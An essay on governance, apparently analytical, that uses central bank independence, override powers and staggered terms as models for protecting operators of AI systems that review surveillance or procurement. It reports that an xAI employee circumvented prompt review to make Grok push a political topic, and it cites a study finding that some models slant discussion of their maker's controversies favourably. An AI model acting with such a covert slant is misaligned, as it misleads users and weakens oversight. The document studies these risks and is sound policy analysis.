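# Central bank and independent agency designs as models for insulating the operators of a protective AI system

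## What a protective AI system is and who could bend it

A protective AI system is an AI system meant to guard people's rights or to check the conduct of governments and companies. For example, it might review police requests to tap telephones and pick out the unlawful ones, or search public contracts for signs of bribery. The operating body is the organisation that runs the system and decides on its updates. An update is any change to the system's training, instructions, permissions or software that alters what it does.

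The people a protective AI system watches often have power over the people who run it. A minister who dislikes what the system flags may be able to dismiss the head of the operating body, withhold its money or order a change. Legislators have long dealt with a similar problem in central banks, which set interest rates and manage a country's money, and in independent agencies, which regulate fields such as banking or broadcasting at some distance from ministers. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote for the Cato Institute that officials in these bodies are set apart by job security, control over the policy instruments the legislature has given them, and some say over their own budget. Such rules provide insulation, meaning they make it harder for outsiders to punish, replace or defund decision-makers for their decisions. With central banks, Tucker worries mainly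 that a government will print money to avoid asking parliament for taxes.

The comparison between a central bank and an operating body has a serious limit. When a rate-setting committee votes, its members have used their own judgement and the matter is closed until the next meeting, so rules that shield the members also shield the decision. An operating body has to protect a system that keeps making decisions after the vote. Its members vote on an update, and the system then handles thousands of cases that none of them will see. One bad vote, or one change that never came to a vote, affects every case until somebody notices. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that an AI agent, a program that acts by itself on a schedule or a trigger, stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has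 moved on.

Failures are also harder to notice in a protective AI system than in a central bank. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), central banks remain accountable because legislators, with help from staff economists, can judge whether inflation is on target. There is no figure like the inflation rate to show that an AI system has quietly let an unlawful request through.

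### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has made probably the best-known attempt at something like a protective AI system. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, until then a chatbot on the government's online services portal, as a cabinet minister that would help make public tenders "100% incorruptible". The decree on the new cabinet did not list Diella among its members. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it functions. It also reports that the government gave no details of the training data, the code or the human supervision.

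AKSHI, a state agency, developed and runs Diella. In December 2025 an anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior AKSHI officials, as Shehu reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. By August 2026 nobody had been indicted or tried, and Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). There is also no sign that anyone used the platform itself for wrongdoing, according to El País' *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Diella still has little work that anyone could corrupt, since the head of the procurement agency told reporters that the project's managers had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

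So the affair is no evidence of a bent AI system, but it did prompt the right question. Andi Hoxhaj, a specialist in law and the Western Balkans at King's College London, asked whether Diella's makers could have set it from the start to approve dubious contracts or give the government unreliable data. Holod's *Создателей борющегося со взятками ИИ-министра заподозрили в коррупции* (2026) relayed his remarks from the New York Times. Little in the arrangement would have stopped the makers, because the prime minister answers for Diella, which has no staff or budget of its own.

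### What the operators control

Most of a system's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, over many examples until the outputs match what the trainers reward. Whoever picks the examples and the rewards therefore shapes what the system will later treat as unlawful. Outsiders may find it very hard to see the result. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 differently worded prompts. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own maker's controversies more favourably than other companies'. The test found no evidence of this for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The tilt was modest. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean wholly favourable answers about their own company and wholly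 unfavourable ones about the rest. Finke and Casper leave open whether any developer intended this, but they argue that ordinary use would never reveal it and that finding it takes a sizeable statistical test.

A protective AI system needs to be assessed again after each update. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on general-purpose AI in policing, takes the strict view that any revision to a model's training can change its behaviour, so approval of one version is no evidence that the next is acceptable.

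Changing the written instructions is a much easier way to alter a system's behavior. Most chatbots work from a system prompt, a text that the operator places before every conversation, and adding a few sentences to it can change the answers within minutes. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies to users. xAI said an employee had altered the prompt to produce a specific response on a political topic (Newsday, 2025). The company said the change was made at about 3:15 a.m. (VentureBeat), and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. xAI promised extra checks and began to publish its prompts.

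Two months later, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions. Users then complained that Grok's answers had moved to the right, and an expert whom Fortune (2025) interviewed attributed the shift to the new prompt. Users' impressions are weak evidence of how far the answers moved. The two incidents are still useful to compare because a rule requiring board approval for prompt changes would have covered the July change, whereas in May an employee bypassed a review rule that xAI already had.

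Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the system elsewhere, or retrain it, without the operating body's knowledge, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. A public body is at least as likely to face the reverse problem, which is that it may never hold the weights because it rents the model from a supplier that keeps them. Diella, for instance, runs on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

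Cutting computing power is an easily overlooked way to weaken a protective AI system. If a finance ministry halves the computing budget, a system that used to read every case may have to sample them, even though its code is unchanged. Permissions determine which records the system can open and which actions it can take, and it cannot flag a request it never receives. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every agent should have a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. That is sensible for most software, but with an expiry date, anyone who wanted to get rid of a protective AI system would only need to block its renewal.

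The power to switch the system off is likewise both the obvious safeguard against a faulty system and the quickest way for a government to stop being watched. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop an AI system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to do so. AI companies have published rules that their models must never resist shutdown, but these rules do not specify who may order one.

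A law that requires the operating body to approve every update would not stop someone from shutting the system down or cutting its computing power without the body's approval, because neither counts as an update.

### Who can reach the levers

Appointers are the ministers, presidents or legislators who choose the operating body's leadership. They rarely touch the system themselves, but they decide who can. Board members vote on updates. Executives run the body day to day and decide what goes to the board and how the paperwork describes it, so the board may never vote on an update that an executive files as routine maintenance. Engineers make the changes and hold the passwords. Suppliers provide the model, the chips or the data centre, and a supplier that replaces its model with a newer one changes the system even if nobody at the operating body asked for it. Auditors test the system from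 outside and report what they find, if someone gives them access.

Central bank law mostly governs appointers and board members. This suits an institution whose board makes the important decisions by vote, but it works less well where one employee with the right password can alter every later decision, as happened at xAI, or where the supplier understands the system better than its owner does. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a study of AI in government agencies, recommends several safeguards against dependence on suppliers: audit rights, the ability to switch providers, enough in-house expertise to evaluate the system, and public development of the AI behind core functions.

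### Pressure, independence and capture

A town's food inspector can face political and industry pressure without anyone asking her for anything. Political pressure comes from people in public office who use their control over jobs, money or law. A week before the summer festival, for example, the mayor mentions that her contract is up for renewal. Industry pressure comes from firms with a stake in the outcome, such as a restaurant chain that tells her it pays its food-safety consultants very well and will soon be hiring.

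Formal independence is the protection from pressure that statutes or charters grant. A restaurant inspector has it if the town charter forbids the mayor to dismiss her for closing a restaurant. Actual independence is the extent to which a body decides against the wishes of those who might pressure it, and the inspector shows it when she closes a restaurant the mayor wants open. Either can exist without the other, since an inspector with no legal protection may still defy the mayor and a protected one may give in to him. Actual independence is harder to measure, because an inspector who never clashes with the mayor may be afraid of him or may simply agree with him.

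Capture means steering a public body toward the interests of a group it should resist or regulate. It can happen without a bribe or even a conversation. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how it could happen to safety evaluators whom an AI company lets into its offices. The team is independent on paper, but the company decides who works there and can end the contract. Their test is to ask who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. This is a good test of exposure to pressure, but it won't identify an official who has come to share the industry's views.

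### The devices

Five devices recur in the law of central banks and independent agencies:

- Fixed terms give an official a set period of office that does not end when the government changes.
- Removal for cause means that an official may lose the post only on stated grounds, such as neglect or misconduct.
- Tenure protection is the joint effect of terms and removal rules, since a ten-year term is worth little if a minister can end it at will, and a strict removal rule is worth little to someone whose appointment runs out next month.
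- Boards with several members oblige an outsider to win over a majority where one frightened or friendly official might otherwise have been enough.
- Independent funding is money that reaches a body without a yearly decision by the politicians or firms it may offend.

### An invented example: the surveillance-review system

The following case is invented to illustrate a real concern. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments have always needed police officers, soldiers and intelligence staff to carry out their orders, and that these people can refuse. Automation weakens that check, because a government that can watch its population by machine needs fewer people who might refuse. A system that reviews surveillance requests would restore a chance to refuse them.

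Suppose a state runs an AI system that reads every surveillance request from its police and intelligence agencies and checks it against the law. If a request looks unlawful, the system flags it, and the agency must wait until a judge has reviewed it. Requests without a flag go ahead. The body that operates the system has a seven-member board that must approve every update. A private supplier provides the underlying model, and outside auditors test each new version before the board votes.

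The government and the supplier each make a demand in the same season. The government wants an update that stops the system from flagging one category of request, the location records of people who attended a demonstration. It argues that the flags are nearly always mistaken and take up judges' time. This could be true, and the board would have to find out. The supplier wants a lighter audit, with fewer tests and less access to the model, arguing that the present one delays each release and exposes trade secrets.

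The demands are connected, because a lighter audit would make it harder to find out whether an update had silenced more than the one category. The government and the supplier also have leverage beyond argument. The government appoints the board's members and proposes the budget, while the supplier holds the weights and employs most of the people who know how the model works.

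## Why delegate to an insulated body, and when to allow overrides

The government in the surveillance example created the review system that it now wants to weaken, and it may have been sincere both times. After a phone-tapping scandal, a promise to check every request wins back trust. When a large demonstration is coming, the same check gets in the way. People who foresee this will discount the promise from the start. A civil servant deciding whether to tell a journalist about a crime has to guess whether the system will still flag a request for her phone records next year.

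The usual case for independent central banks starts from a problem economists call time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best once people have acted on it.

### Promises that a government will want to break

Kydland and Prescott (1977) give the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams or levees. But if people build anyway, it becomes sensible for the government to protect their houses. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers later build the levees. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

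Patents work the same way. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if anyone could copy it. But if a government allowed copying on that basis, there would soon be few new inventions, so patent law sets inventors' rights in advance.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at every date, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later choices will be made the same way. They show that a consistent policy is usually worse than the best plan. In a two-period example, the second-period policymaker takes first-period decisions as given, and so has no reason to consider how people's expectations of second-period policy affected those decisions. This can happen even if the policymaker is neither short-sighted nor corrupt and everybody agrees on the goal.

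Their main application was inflation, the rate at which prices rise. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster, labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms sell, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, add that governments are also tempted to create surprise inflation because it shrinks the real value of their debt. American public debt was around $1 trillion in 1981, so each extra 1 per cent of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. Governments can't regularly gain in either way, because people who understand their incentives will expect the inflation.

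### The model

Two equations are enough to show the argument:

x = b(π − πᵉ)

L = ½π² + ½λ(x − k)²

- π is inflation, in per cent a year.
- πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages.
- x is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's production exceeds its normal level.
- b is the number of points of output that one point of surprise inflation buys.
- L is society's loss, so lower is better.
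- k is the output gap that society would like. It is above zero because taxes and other distortions keep normal production below what people would choose.
- λ is the weight that society puts on missing its output goal, compared with the weight on inflation.

According to the first equation, only surprise inflation moves output. According to the second, society dislikes inflation and also dislikes falling short of k.

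Suppose λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, and people expect no inflation. If the government delivers none, output stays at its normal level and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 16 = 4. But with wages already fixed, the government's best choice is inflation of about 1.33, which raises output by the same amount and cuts the loss to about 2.67.

People who work this out will expect inflation of 1.33 instead of zero. The government's best response is then 1.78, and if people expect 1.78, it is 1.93. The sequence settles at 2, where the harm from slightly more inflation would equal the benefit of the extra output. We can also find this directly by solving for the π that the government picks when πᵉ is fixed, which satisfies π + λb(x − k) = 0. Once inflation matches what people expect, x is zero, so π = λbk = 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2.

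Economists call this outcome discretion, because the government decides afresh each time. The loss is ½ × 4 + 4 = 6. That is 2 more than it would be with a promise of zero inflation that everyone believed, and output is no higher.

Barro and Gordon examined whether concern for its reputation could be enough to make a government keep its promise. They supposed that a government that cheats loses people's trust for one period and then regains it. The government compares the gain from cheating now, which they call the temptation, with the later loss from being distrusted, which they call the enforcement. In the numbers above, the temptation is 1.33 and the enforcement is 2, since next year's loss will be 6 instead of 4. So the government keeps its word only if it gives next year's losses at least two-thirds as much weight as this year's, which a government with an election in six months may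 not do. In Barro and Gordon's own version, the temptation to break the ideal rule always exceeds the enforcement, and reputation holds inflation between the ideal and discretionary levels. The more impatient the policymaker, the closer inflation is to the discretionary level.

### Rogoff's conservative central banker

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed delegating the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the model, this delegate has a lower λ, so she is less tempted to inflate and needs less self-restraint.

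If her λ is 0.1, she chooses inflation of 0.1 × 1 × 4 = 0.4. Society's own λ is still 0.5, so its loss is ½ × 0.16 + 4 = 4.08, very close to the loss of 4 under a perfectly believable promise.

However, once people have agreed wages expecting inflation of 0.4, the government that appointed her would like to overrule her and push inflation up to about 1.47. Output would rise by about 1.07, and the loss would fall by about 0.85, to about 3.23. If the government's penalty for overruling her is smaller than that reduction, it will do so. People will foresee this, so expected inflation will return to 2 and the loss to 6, the same as without delegation.

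Repeating the calculation for other delegates gives the following results:

| Delegate's λ | Inflation | Society's loss if the government leaves her alone | Government's gain from one surprise override |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (same as society's) | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.72 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.08 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.33 |

The more a delegate's views differ from the government's, the more protection she needs. Suppose the government incurs a penalty of 0.5 for an override. It would then overrule a strict delegate with a λ of 0.1 but not a moderate one with a λ of 0.3, so the country would do better to appoint the moderate. In weakly protected posts, strict delegates may achieve less than moderate ones.

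The five devices of central bank and agency law all make overrides harder. Tenure protection means that a government that wants a new governor must wait for a vacancy or prove misconduct, perhaps in court. A board means that the government must deal with several people. Independent funding removes the government's easiest punishment, which is to cut the budget without saying why. Interference is still possible, since a legislature can usually repeal the law.

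Nobody can measure these costs in the model's units, so a legislator cannot use the model to decide whether a seven-year term is long enough. The model does show that the answer depends on the stakes, because devices that are strong enough in a quiet year may fail when a government has more to gain from an override. In the surveillance example, the government would gain most from silencing the system in the weeks when people most needed it.

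### McCallum's objection

Bennett McCallum made the best-known objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). If a government can't be trusted to keep a promise about inflation, there is no clear reason to trust its promise to leave the central bank alone. Contracts between a government and its central bank, he wrote, "merely relocate" the motive for inconsistency. He also denied that a central bank without a binding commitment must give in to the temptation to inflate, since a bank that understands the problem can choose not to.

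McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, defends central bank independence on the grounds that the benefits of easy money arrive before the inflation. Output and employment begin to rise within two or three months, while inflation comes after one or two years. Impatient politicians will therefore ease too much, even if they aren't trying to create surprise inflation.

*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) reviews the 1995 objection and several economists' replies to it. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied that the protection only has to deter changes while existing wage and loan contracts run, because surprise inflation has no benefit once people have renegotiated them.

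Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, explain that political institutions that divide power slow, and sometimes block, attempts to change the terms of delegation. Their example of a credible delegation is the European Central Bank, whose statute is part of a treaty that every member state must agree to amend. A finance minister acting alone can break a promise about inflation, but cannot change the statute without the agreement of many other people.

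Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, sided with McCallum. In his model the government announces a penalty that the central banker will suffer for inflation. It may change the penalty later, but it then suffers a loss that grows with the size of the change. In a single round, this reduces inflation from 2 to about 0.62, using the formulas that Rotondi reproduces, the numbers above and a weight of 1 on that loss. But zero inflation becomes harder to sustain through reputation. The government must now value next year's losses at about 87 per cent of this year's, where without delegation 67 per cent was enough. This is because delegation also makes the outcome after a broken promise less bad, which gives the government less reason to keep its promise.

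Jensen's result is sound on its own terms, but it concerns only whether delegation can deliver the ideal, and most countries would be pleased to get from 2 to 0.62. Other modelling choices also lead to different answers. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* finds that delegation can do more than relocate the problem, because suitable penalty schemes can keep inflation at zero in economies where direct control could not. These economies discount the future heavily, which is where reputation alone does worst. Rotondi replies that Jensen left out the central banker's reputation. A governor who wants people to believe her next target has her own reasons to stick to the one she has announced, so delegation can work even when replacing her is difficult but not prohibitively so.

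Part of the dispute is about secrecy. Two of the replies that Rotondi surveys depend on the assumption that the public can see the terms of delegation, even if it can't fully see what the policymaker does. The public would then notice at once if a government changed the terms. Jensen objected that this assumes away the problem, and Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff pointed out that a government could privately compensate a central banker for tolerating more inflation.

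McCallum is right that delegation cannot create commitment where none exists. A government with no respect for its promises will not respect a statute either, and the Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* even calls legal independence a poor predictor of policy. But delegation can still help by moving the problem to where a breach is easier to see. Most people can't tell whether an interest rate is a quarter point too low, while almost everyone notices if the governor is sacked. That advantage disappears if the government can get its way through a private conversation, so delegation needs rules about openness as well as dismissal.

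### Lohmann's costly override

Even if overrides do the damage, ruling them out entirely has a drawback, because a conservative central banker responds too little when something goes badly wrong. Rogoff's analysis included unexpected economic shocks, so he did not recommend the strictest banker available. The simple model above leaves shocks out, which is why the delegate with a λ of zero looks best in the table.

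In 1992 Susanne Lohmann proposed a way to keep most of the benefit. The government appoints a conservative central banker but can overrule her at a fixed cost. It lets her decisions stand in ordinary times, when the gain from overruling her is smaller than the cost, and can step in during a disaster.

This appears in the model if a shock cuts output after people have agreed their wages. To keep the arithmetic simple, expected inflation stays at 0.4 and the delegate's λ at 0.1. Without a shock, the government gains 0.85 from an override. If the shock cuts output by 4 points, the delegate raises inflation only to about 0.76, but the government would like 2.8 and would now gain about 3.1 from an override. With an override cost of 2, the government would override only if a shock exceeded about 2.3 points. In a full version of the model, people would allow for such episodes and expect slightly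 more inflation.

Lohmann's central banker can do this calculation too. She would rather compromise than lose control altogether, so in a severe slump she raises inflation just enough to make an override not worthwhile, to about 1.17 in the example. The override power therefore changes her decision even though the government never has to use it.

The historical record is hard to interpret when a government has never used its override. The central bank may have been free to do as it thought right, or it may have given way every time the government was serious about using it.

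### Override powers in four countries

Canada wrote its override into law after a dispute between the government and the head of its central bank. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government fell out with the governor of the Bank of Canada, James Coyne, largely over his tight monetary policy. The government had no legal power to instruct him, so it introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the Senate rejected it, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted on a clearer arrangement, and Parliament put one into the Bank of Canada Act in 1967.

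Under that Act the finance minister and the governor must consult regularly. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive, which the bank must obey. The directive must be specific and cover a stated period. The government must publish it at once in the official gazette and lay it before Parliament within fifteen days, or soon after Parliament returns if it is not sitting. The expectation in Canada is that a governor who received a directive would probably resign, which gives the government another reason not to issue one.

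Australia's Reserve Bank Act of 1959 goes further in letting the bank state its objections. The treasurer and the bank's board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board sends the treasurer a written statement of its position. The government may then set the policy by a formal order, for which it accepts responsibility. The treasurer must put the order, the government's reasons and the board's statement before both houses of parliament within fifteen sitting days, so that members can compare the two cases. A Labor government introduced a bill in 2023 to abolish this power to override the bank. Opponents argued that repeal would weaken democratic accountability, and the attempt failed.

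New Zealand separated choosing the goal of monetary policy from the daily decisions about how to meet it. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989 required the finance minister and the governor to agree on an inflation target for the governor's term and to publish it. The governor then set interest rates freely and was accountable for the result. In *Central Bank Independence*, Don Brash, who was governor at the time, calls publishing the target "a crucial safeguard". The Act, replaced in 2021, also let the government substitute a different economic objective by public order, for up to twelve months at a time. In practice, it was easier for governments to renegotiate the target. After the 1996 election, a new coalition wanted looser policy, so the minister and Brash signed an agreement that widened the target from 0–2 per cent to 0–3 per cent.

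Britain's override is the narrowest of the four. The Bank of England Act of 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy only if the public interest and extreme economic circumstances require them. The Treasury must consult the governor first. Its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and ends after three months in any case. But the government sets the inflation target and can change it without claiming an emergency.

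None of these four powers has a recorded use, but Lohmann's model is a reason not to treat this as proof of independence. The Coyne affair suggests that having no override can be worse than having one, because a government with no lawful way to win a dispute may target the governor personally instead. A formal power also makes it harder to apply pressure quietly, because a governor who receives an improper request by telephone can tell the minister to put it in writing and publish it.

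In the surveillance example, a rule on the Canadian model would let the government order the system to stop flagging demonstrators' location records. A minister would have to sign the order, name the category, set an end date and defend the order in parliament. Some governments would still issue it, while others would decide that the flags didn't matter enough to justify doing so.

### Tucker's conditions for delegation

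Time inconsistency alone can't justify insulating a body, because it occurs almost everywhere in politics. Governments promise to balance budgets, maintain bridges and stay out of wars, and few people would hand all of these decisions to unelected boards. Paul Tucker's *Unelected Power* (2018) sets out when a legislature may properly delegate to an insulated body.

He thinks legislators should insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if they can specify its goal and society's preferences about that goal are fairly stable. There has to be a real commitment problem with serious costs. The agency's tools should be likely to work, and there should be experts outside it who can judge how it uses them. It should not have to make large choices about who gets what, about society's values or about the distribution of political power. Legislators must be able to oversee both the agency's conduct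 and the arrangement as a whole. Society should also be able to reward officials with public esteem, so that they have something to lose by failing.

An insulated body most needs a clear goal that outsiders can monitor. Without one, the rules that protect an honest board from a minister also protect a lazy or captured one, and outsiders can't tell which kind of board they have. A clear goal also makes an override politically riskier. If the government sacks the governor while inflation is on target, the public can see that she wasn't sacked for missing the target. Without a clear goal, the government can always say that she failed.

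Tucker's list has its own drawback. When a legislature withholds a decision from an insulated body because the goal is vague or the values are contested, elected politicians have to make it, and their promises about it will be no more believable than before.

### Bailey on financial stability

Much of central banks' work fits poorly with Tucker's conditions. Most central banks have two jobs, keeping inflation down and keeping the financial system from collapsing. In a speech at Columbia University in April, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argued that independence means something different in each. He calls delegation for financial stability a "less robust contract" (Bailey, 2026, *Central bank independence*).

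Monetary policy and financial stability policy face a similar commitment problem. Governments want safe banks, but they are also tempted to lower standards to get more lending and growth. A statute can define the goal of monetary policy more clearly, because an inflation target is a single number that everyone can check. Financial stability means the absence of a crisis, which may come from many directions, and it is hard to say how much risk is acceptable.

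Private interests also get more involved. An interest rate affects everybody in a general way, while a rule on how much capital banks must hold affects particular firms, which know exactly what it costs them. A regulator uses many such rules, and each may look dispensable even though the set is essential, so a lobbyist can always ask for just one exception. Bailey reports that pressure is strongest where the central bank supervises individual firms. It also grows as the last crisis recedes, which is when a regulator ought to be building up defences. Other government departments also feel entitled to a say, and new rules often require changes in legislation, which involves ministers again.

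His remedy is to give both jobs one goal, the value of money. For monetary policy this would mean stable prices, and for financial stability policy it would mean that a pound in one bank account is always worth the same as a pound in any other. He hopes this would give financial stability policy a firmer anchor, and thinks its independence is not robust enough at present.

The proposal makes the purpose easier to explain, but it doesn't provide a second number to check. Bank deposits can hold their full value for years while risks build up, so the measure would look perfect until it failed. Bailey leaves open whether central banks should protect only money in this area, since a financial system may also fail households and firms by not providing other services. He is describing pressures on his own institution and has an interest in stronger protection for it. Even so, his account of why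 some mandates are easier to defend than others is persuasive, and a body that runs a protective AI system may well be closer to his second case.

### The democratic objection

One good objection to giving unelected people this much power starts from the economists' own model. Rogoff's central banker is chosen because she cares less about lost output than the public does. The defence is that the public ends up better off by its own standards, which holds as long as everyone agrees on those standards. In the model they do, because it uses one λ for the whole of society.

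In real politics people disagree about λ. Someone who may lose her job in a recession will weigh unemployment more heavily than someone who lives on the interest from bonds. If a majority that cares more about jobs wins an election and the new government overrules the central bank, this is indistinguishable from cheating in the model, though voters would see it as the result of the election. Devices that make cheating harder make it equally hard for a new majority to change course, so they allow an earlier majority to bind a later one.

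Debelle and Fischer note that Germany's Bundesbank, the model for many later central banks, kept inflation low in the early 1980s and again in 1993–94, but that doing so caused large losses of output. They conclude that economic research has not shown that more independence is always better. John Q (2011), in *Inflation targets and central bank independence*, accepts that a higher inflation target would reduce the central bank's independence, and thinks this would be good.

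A body insulated from voters can still be influenced by other groups. Adam Posen, whose work Rotondi summarises, argued that independence lasts only if a coalition in society is willing to defend it, and that for central banks this coalition is mainly the financial industry. The bank's policy will then tend to reflect what that industry wants. Critics have disputed his statistics, but his reasoning suggests that statutes alone may not secure independence. Insulation from voters may make a body more dependent on the approval of the people it deals with every day.

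Bailey returned to this question in September in *The institutional form of independent central banks* (2026), where he argues that a central bank's authority comes from elected representatives. Parliament defines the Bank of England's objectives and powers, can change them, and questions its officials in committee. He also distinguishes the many things on which citizens have competing interests from a few goods, such as sound money, that are valuable to everyone. He concedes that interest rates affect savers and borrowers differently, and that the Bank can't prove it is right by pointing out that some critics find it too close to finance while financiers find it too strict.

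This is a good reply where elected politicians actually choose the goal. McCallum would have Congress pick a price index and tell the Federal Reserve to hold it steady, which would leave the Fed with a technical task. A majority that cares more about jobs can then argue for a different target, as New Zealand's coalition did in 1996, without interfering in any particular decision. The reply is weaker for financial stability, because the goal is vague and whoever applies it must settle the trade-offs.

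How easily a legislature can use its right to amend also matters. Britain can rewrite the Bank of England's mandate with an ordinary Act of Parliament, while changing the European Central Bank's mandate requires every member state to agree. Giordani and Spagnolo count that difficulty as a strength, but a democrat may reasonably count it as a defect. No level of difficulty satisfies both views, because the same obstacle stops both opportunists and reformers.

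Timing can partly distinguish the two. A government that cheats on inflation gains by acting after people have committed themselves, whereas one whose purpose has really changed loses little by announcing the change and waiting. A law could therefore make slow, public changes of goal fairly easy and sudden ones hard. Emergencies need an exception, and the British power is a reasonable model because it takes effect at once but expires unless Parliament renews its consent. In the surveillance example, the law could let parliament narrow what the system checks, but only for records created after the change was published, so the civil servant who had already telephoned the journalist would keep the protection she had relied on.

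## Fixed and staggered terms

A government can wait for seats on an insulated body to fall vacant and appoint people who agree with it, which lets it seek different decisions without changing the law or issuing an override. A fixed term determines how long it must wait. Many legislatures also stagger the terms so that they expire on different dates and no government fills every seat at once.

### Terms at three central banks

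The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve Board have 14-year terms. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent, and one term ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year. The terms belong to the seats, so a governor who resigns two years early leaves her successor only those two years. This keeps the expiry dates evenly spaced and limits what a president can gain from a resignation. According to the Federal Reserve, a governor who has served a full term can't have another, but one who took over an unfinished term may then be appointed to a full one. The chair, who must also be a governor, has a separate four-year term that the president and Senate can renew.

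European leaders jointly choose the six members of the European Central Bank's Executive Board, each for a single eight-year term. When the bank opened in 1998, the first members received terms of four to eight years so that they wouldn't all leave together. The board sets interest rates with the heads of the national central banks. Each country appoints its own central bank head under its own rules, for at least five years.

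The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates. The governor serves a single eight-year term. The three deputy governors on the committee serve renewable five-year terms, and the four outside experts serve renewable three-year terms. The governor fills the ninth seat after consulting the finance minister. A government that lasts five years will therefore fill or renew at least seven of the nine seats. This influence over appointments matters less than it would elsewhere, because a British government that wants looser policy can openly change the inflation target.

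### How many seats one government fills

If the seats turn over at a steady rate, a short formula gives the answer:

seats filled = number of seats × years in power ÷ average years served

If all seven governors serve 14 years, a president fills two seats in a four-year term (7 × 4 ÷ 14 = 2). A president who wins a second term fills a fourth seat, and so gains a majority, only in January of the eighth year. But if governors leave after seven years on average, one seat opens each year, and a president can fill a majority of four seats in a single term (7 × 4 ÷ 7 = 4).

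The second case is much closer to what happens. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board* (2026) puts governors' average service since 1936 at 6.8 years, with a median of 5.2. Turnover depends on the average, so a four-year president would fill about 4.1 seats on average, but the number varies. Jimmy Carter appointed six new governors in four years and Gerald Ford five in under two and a half, while Dwight Eisenhower appointed four in eight.

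Most of the reasons Federal Reserve governors leave early are unrelated to politics. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *What if Another Federal Reserve Board Vacancy Opens Before 2017?* (2015) points out that most governors are appointed to partly completed terms, and that many are professors whose universities will hold their jobs for only two or three years. Chairs and vice chairs tend to leave the board when their four-year terms in those posts end. The long term protects governors who want to stay, but no law requires governors to serve all of it.

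### Gaining influence without dismissing anyone

The simplest method is to appoint people who already share the government's outlook. *Party politics and the survival of central bank governors* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2014) traced the party ties of 195 governors in 30 European democracies between 1945 and 2012. Right-wing governments chose someone with a right-wing background half the time. Left-wing governments chose someone with a left-wing background 30 per cent of the time and someone with a right-wing background 23 per cent of the time, according to Ennser-Jedenastik's summary for a London School of Economics blog.

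Stronger legal protection may encourage governments to appoint partisans, since governments will have less influence over appointees later. Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 appointments to the top of some 100 European regulators and concluded that governments did compensate in this way, according to the Austrian Science Fund's *Between party politics and independence*. The evidence is mixed, though. In a smaller dataset of his, 38 per cent of the heads of highly independent agencies had party ties, compared with 29 per cent at the least independent ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

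Renewable terms give the appointer influence over someone already in office. A member who wants a second term has a reason not to annoy whoever grants it, even if nobody applies explicit pressure. The Bank of England's outside experts come up for renewal within three years, while members of the European Central Bank's board never do. The member may also have to please the original appointer's successor. The term of Kevin Warsh, the Fed's new chair, ends in May 2030, after Donald Trump leaves office. Mint's *The midterms give Fed more room to raise rates* points out that he may need the support of a Democratic president and Senate to get another. Single terms avoid this problem, although a member who can't be renewed may want to please her next employer instead.

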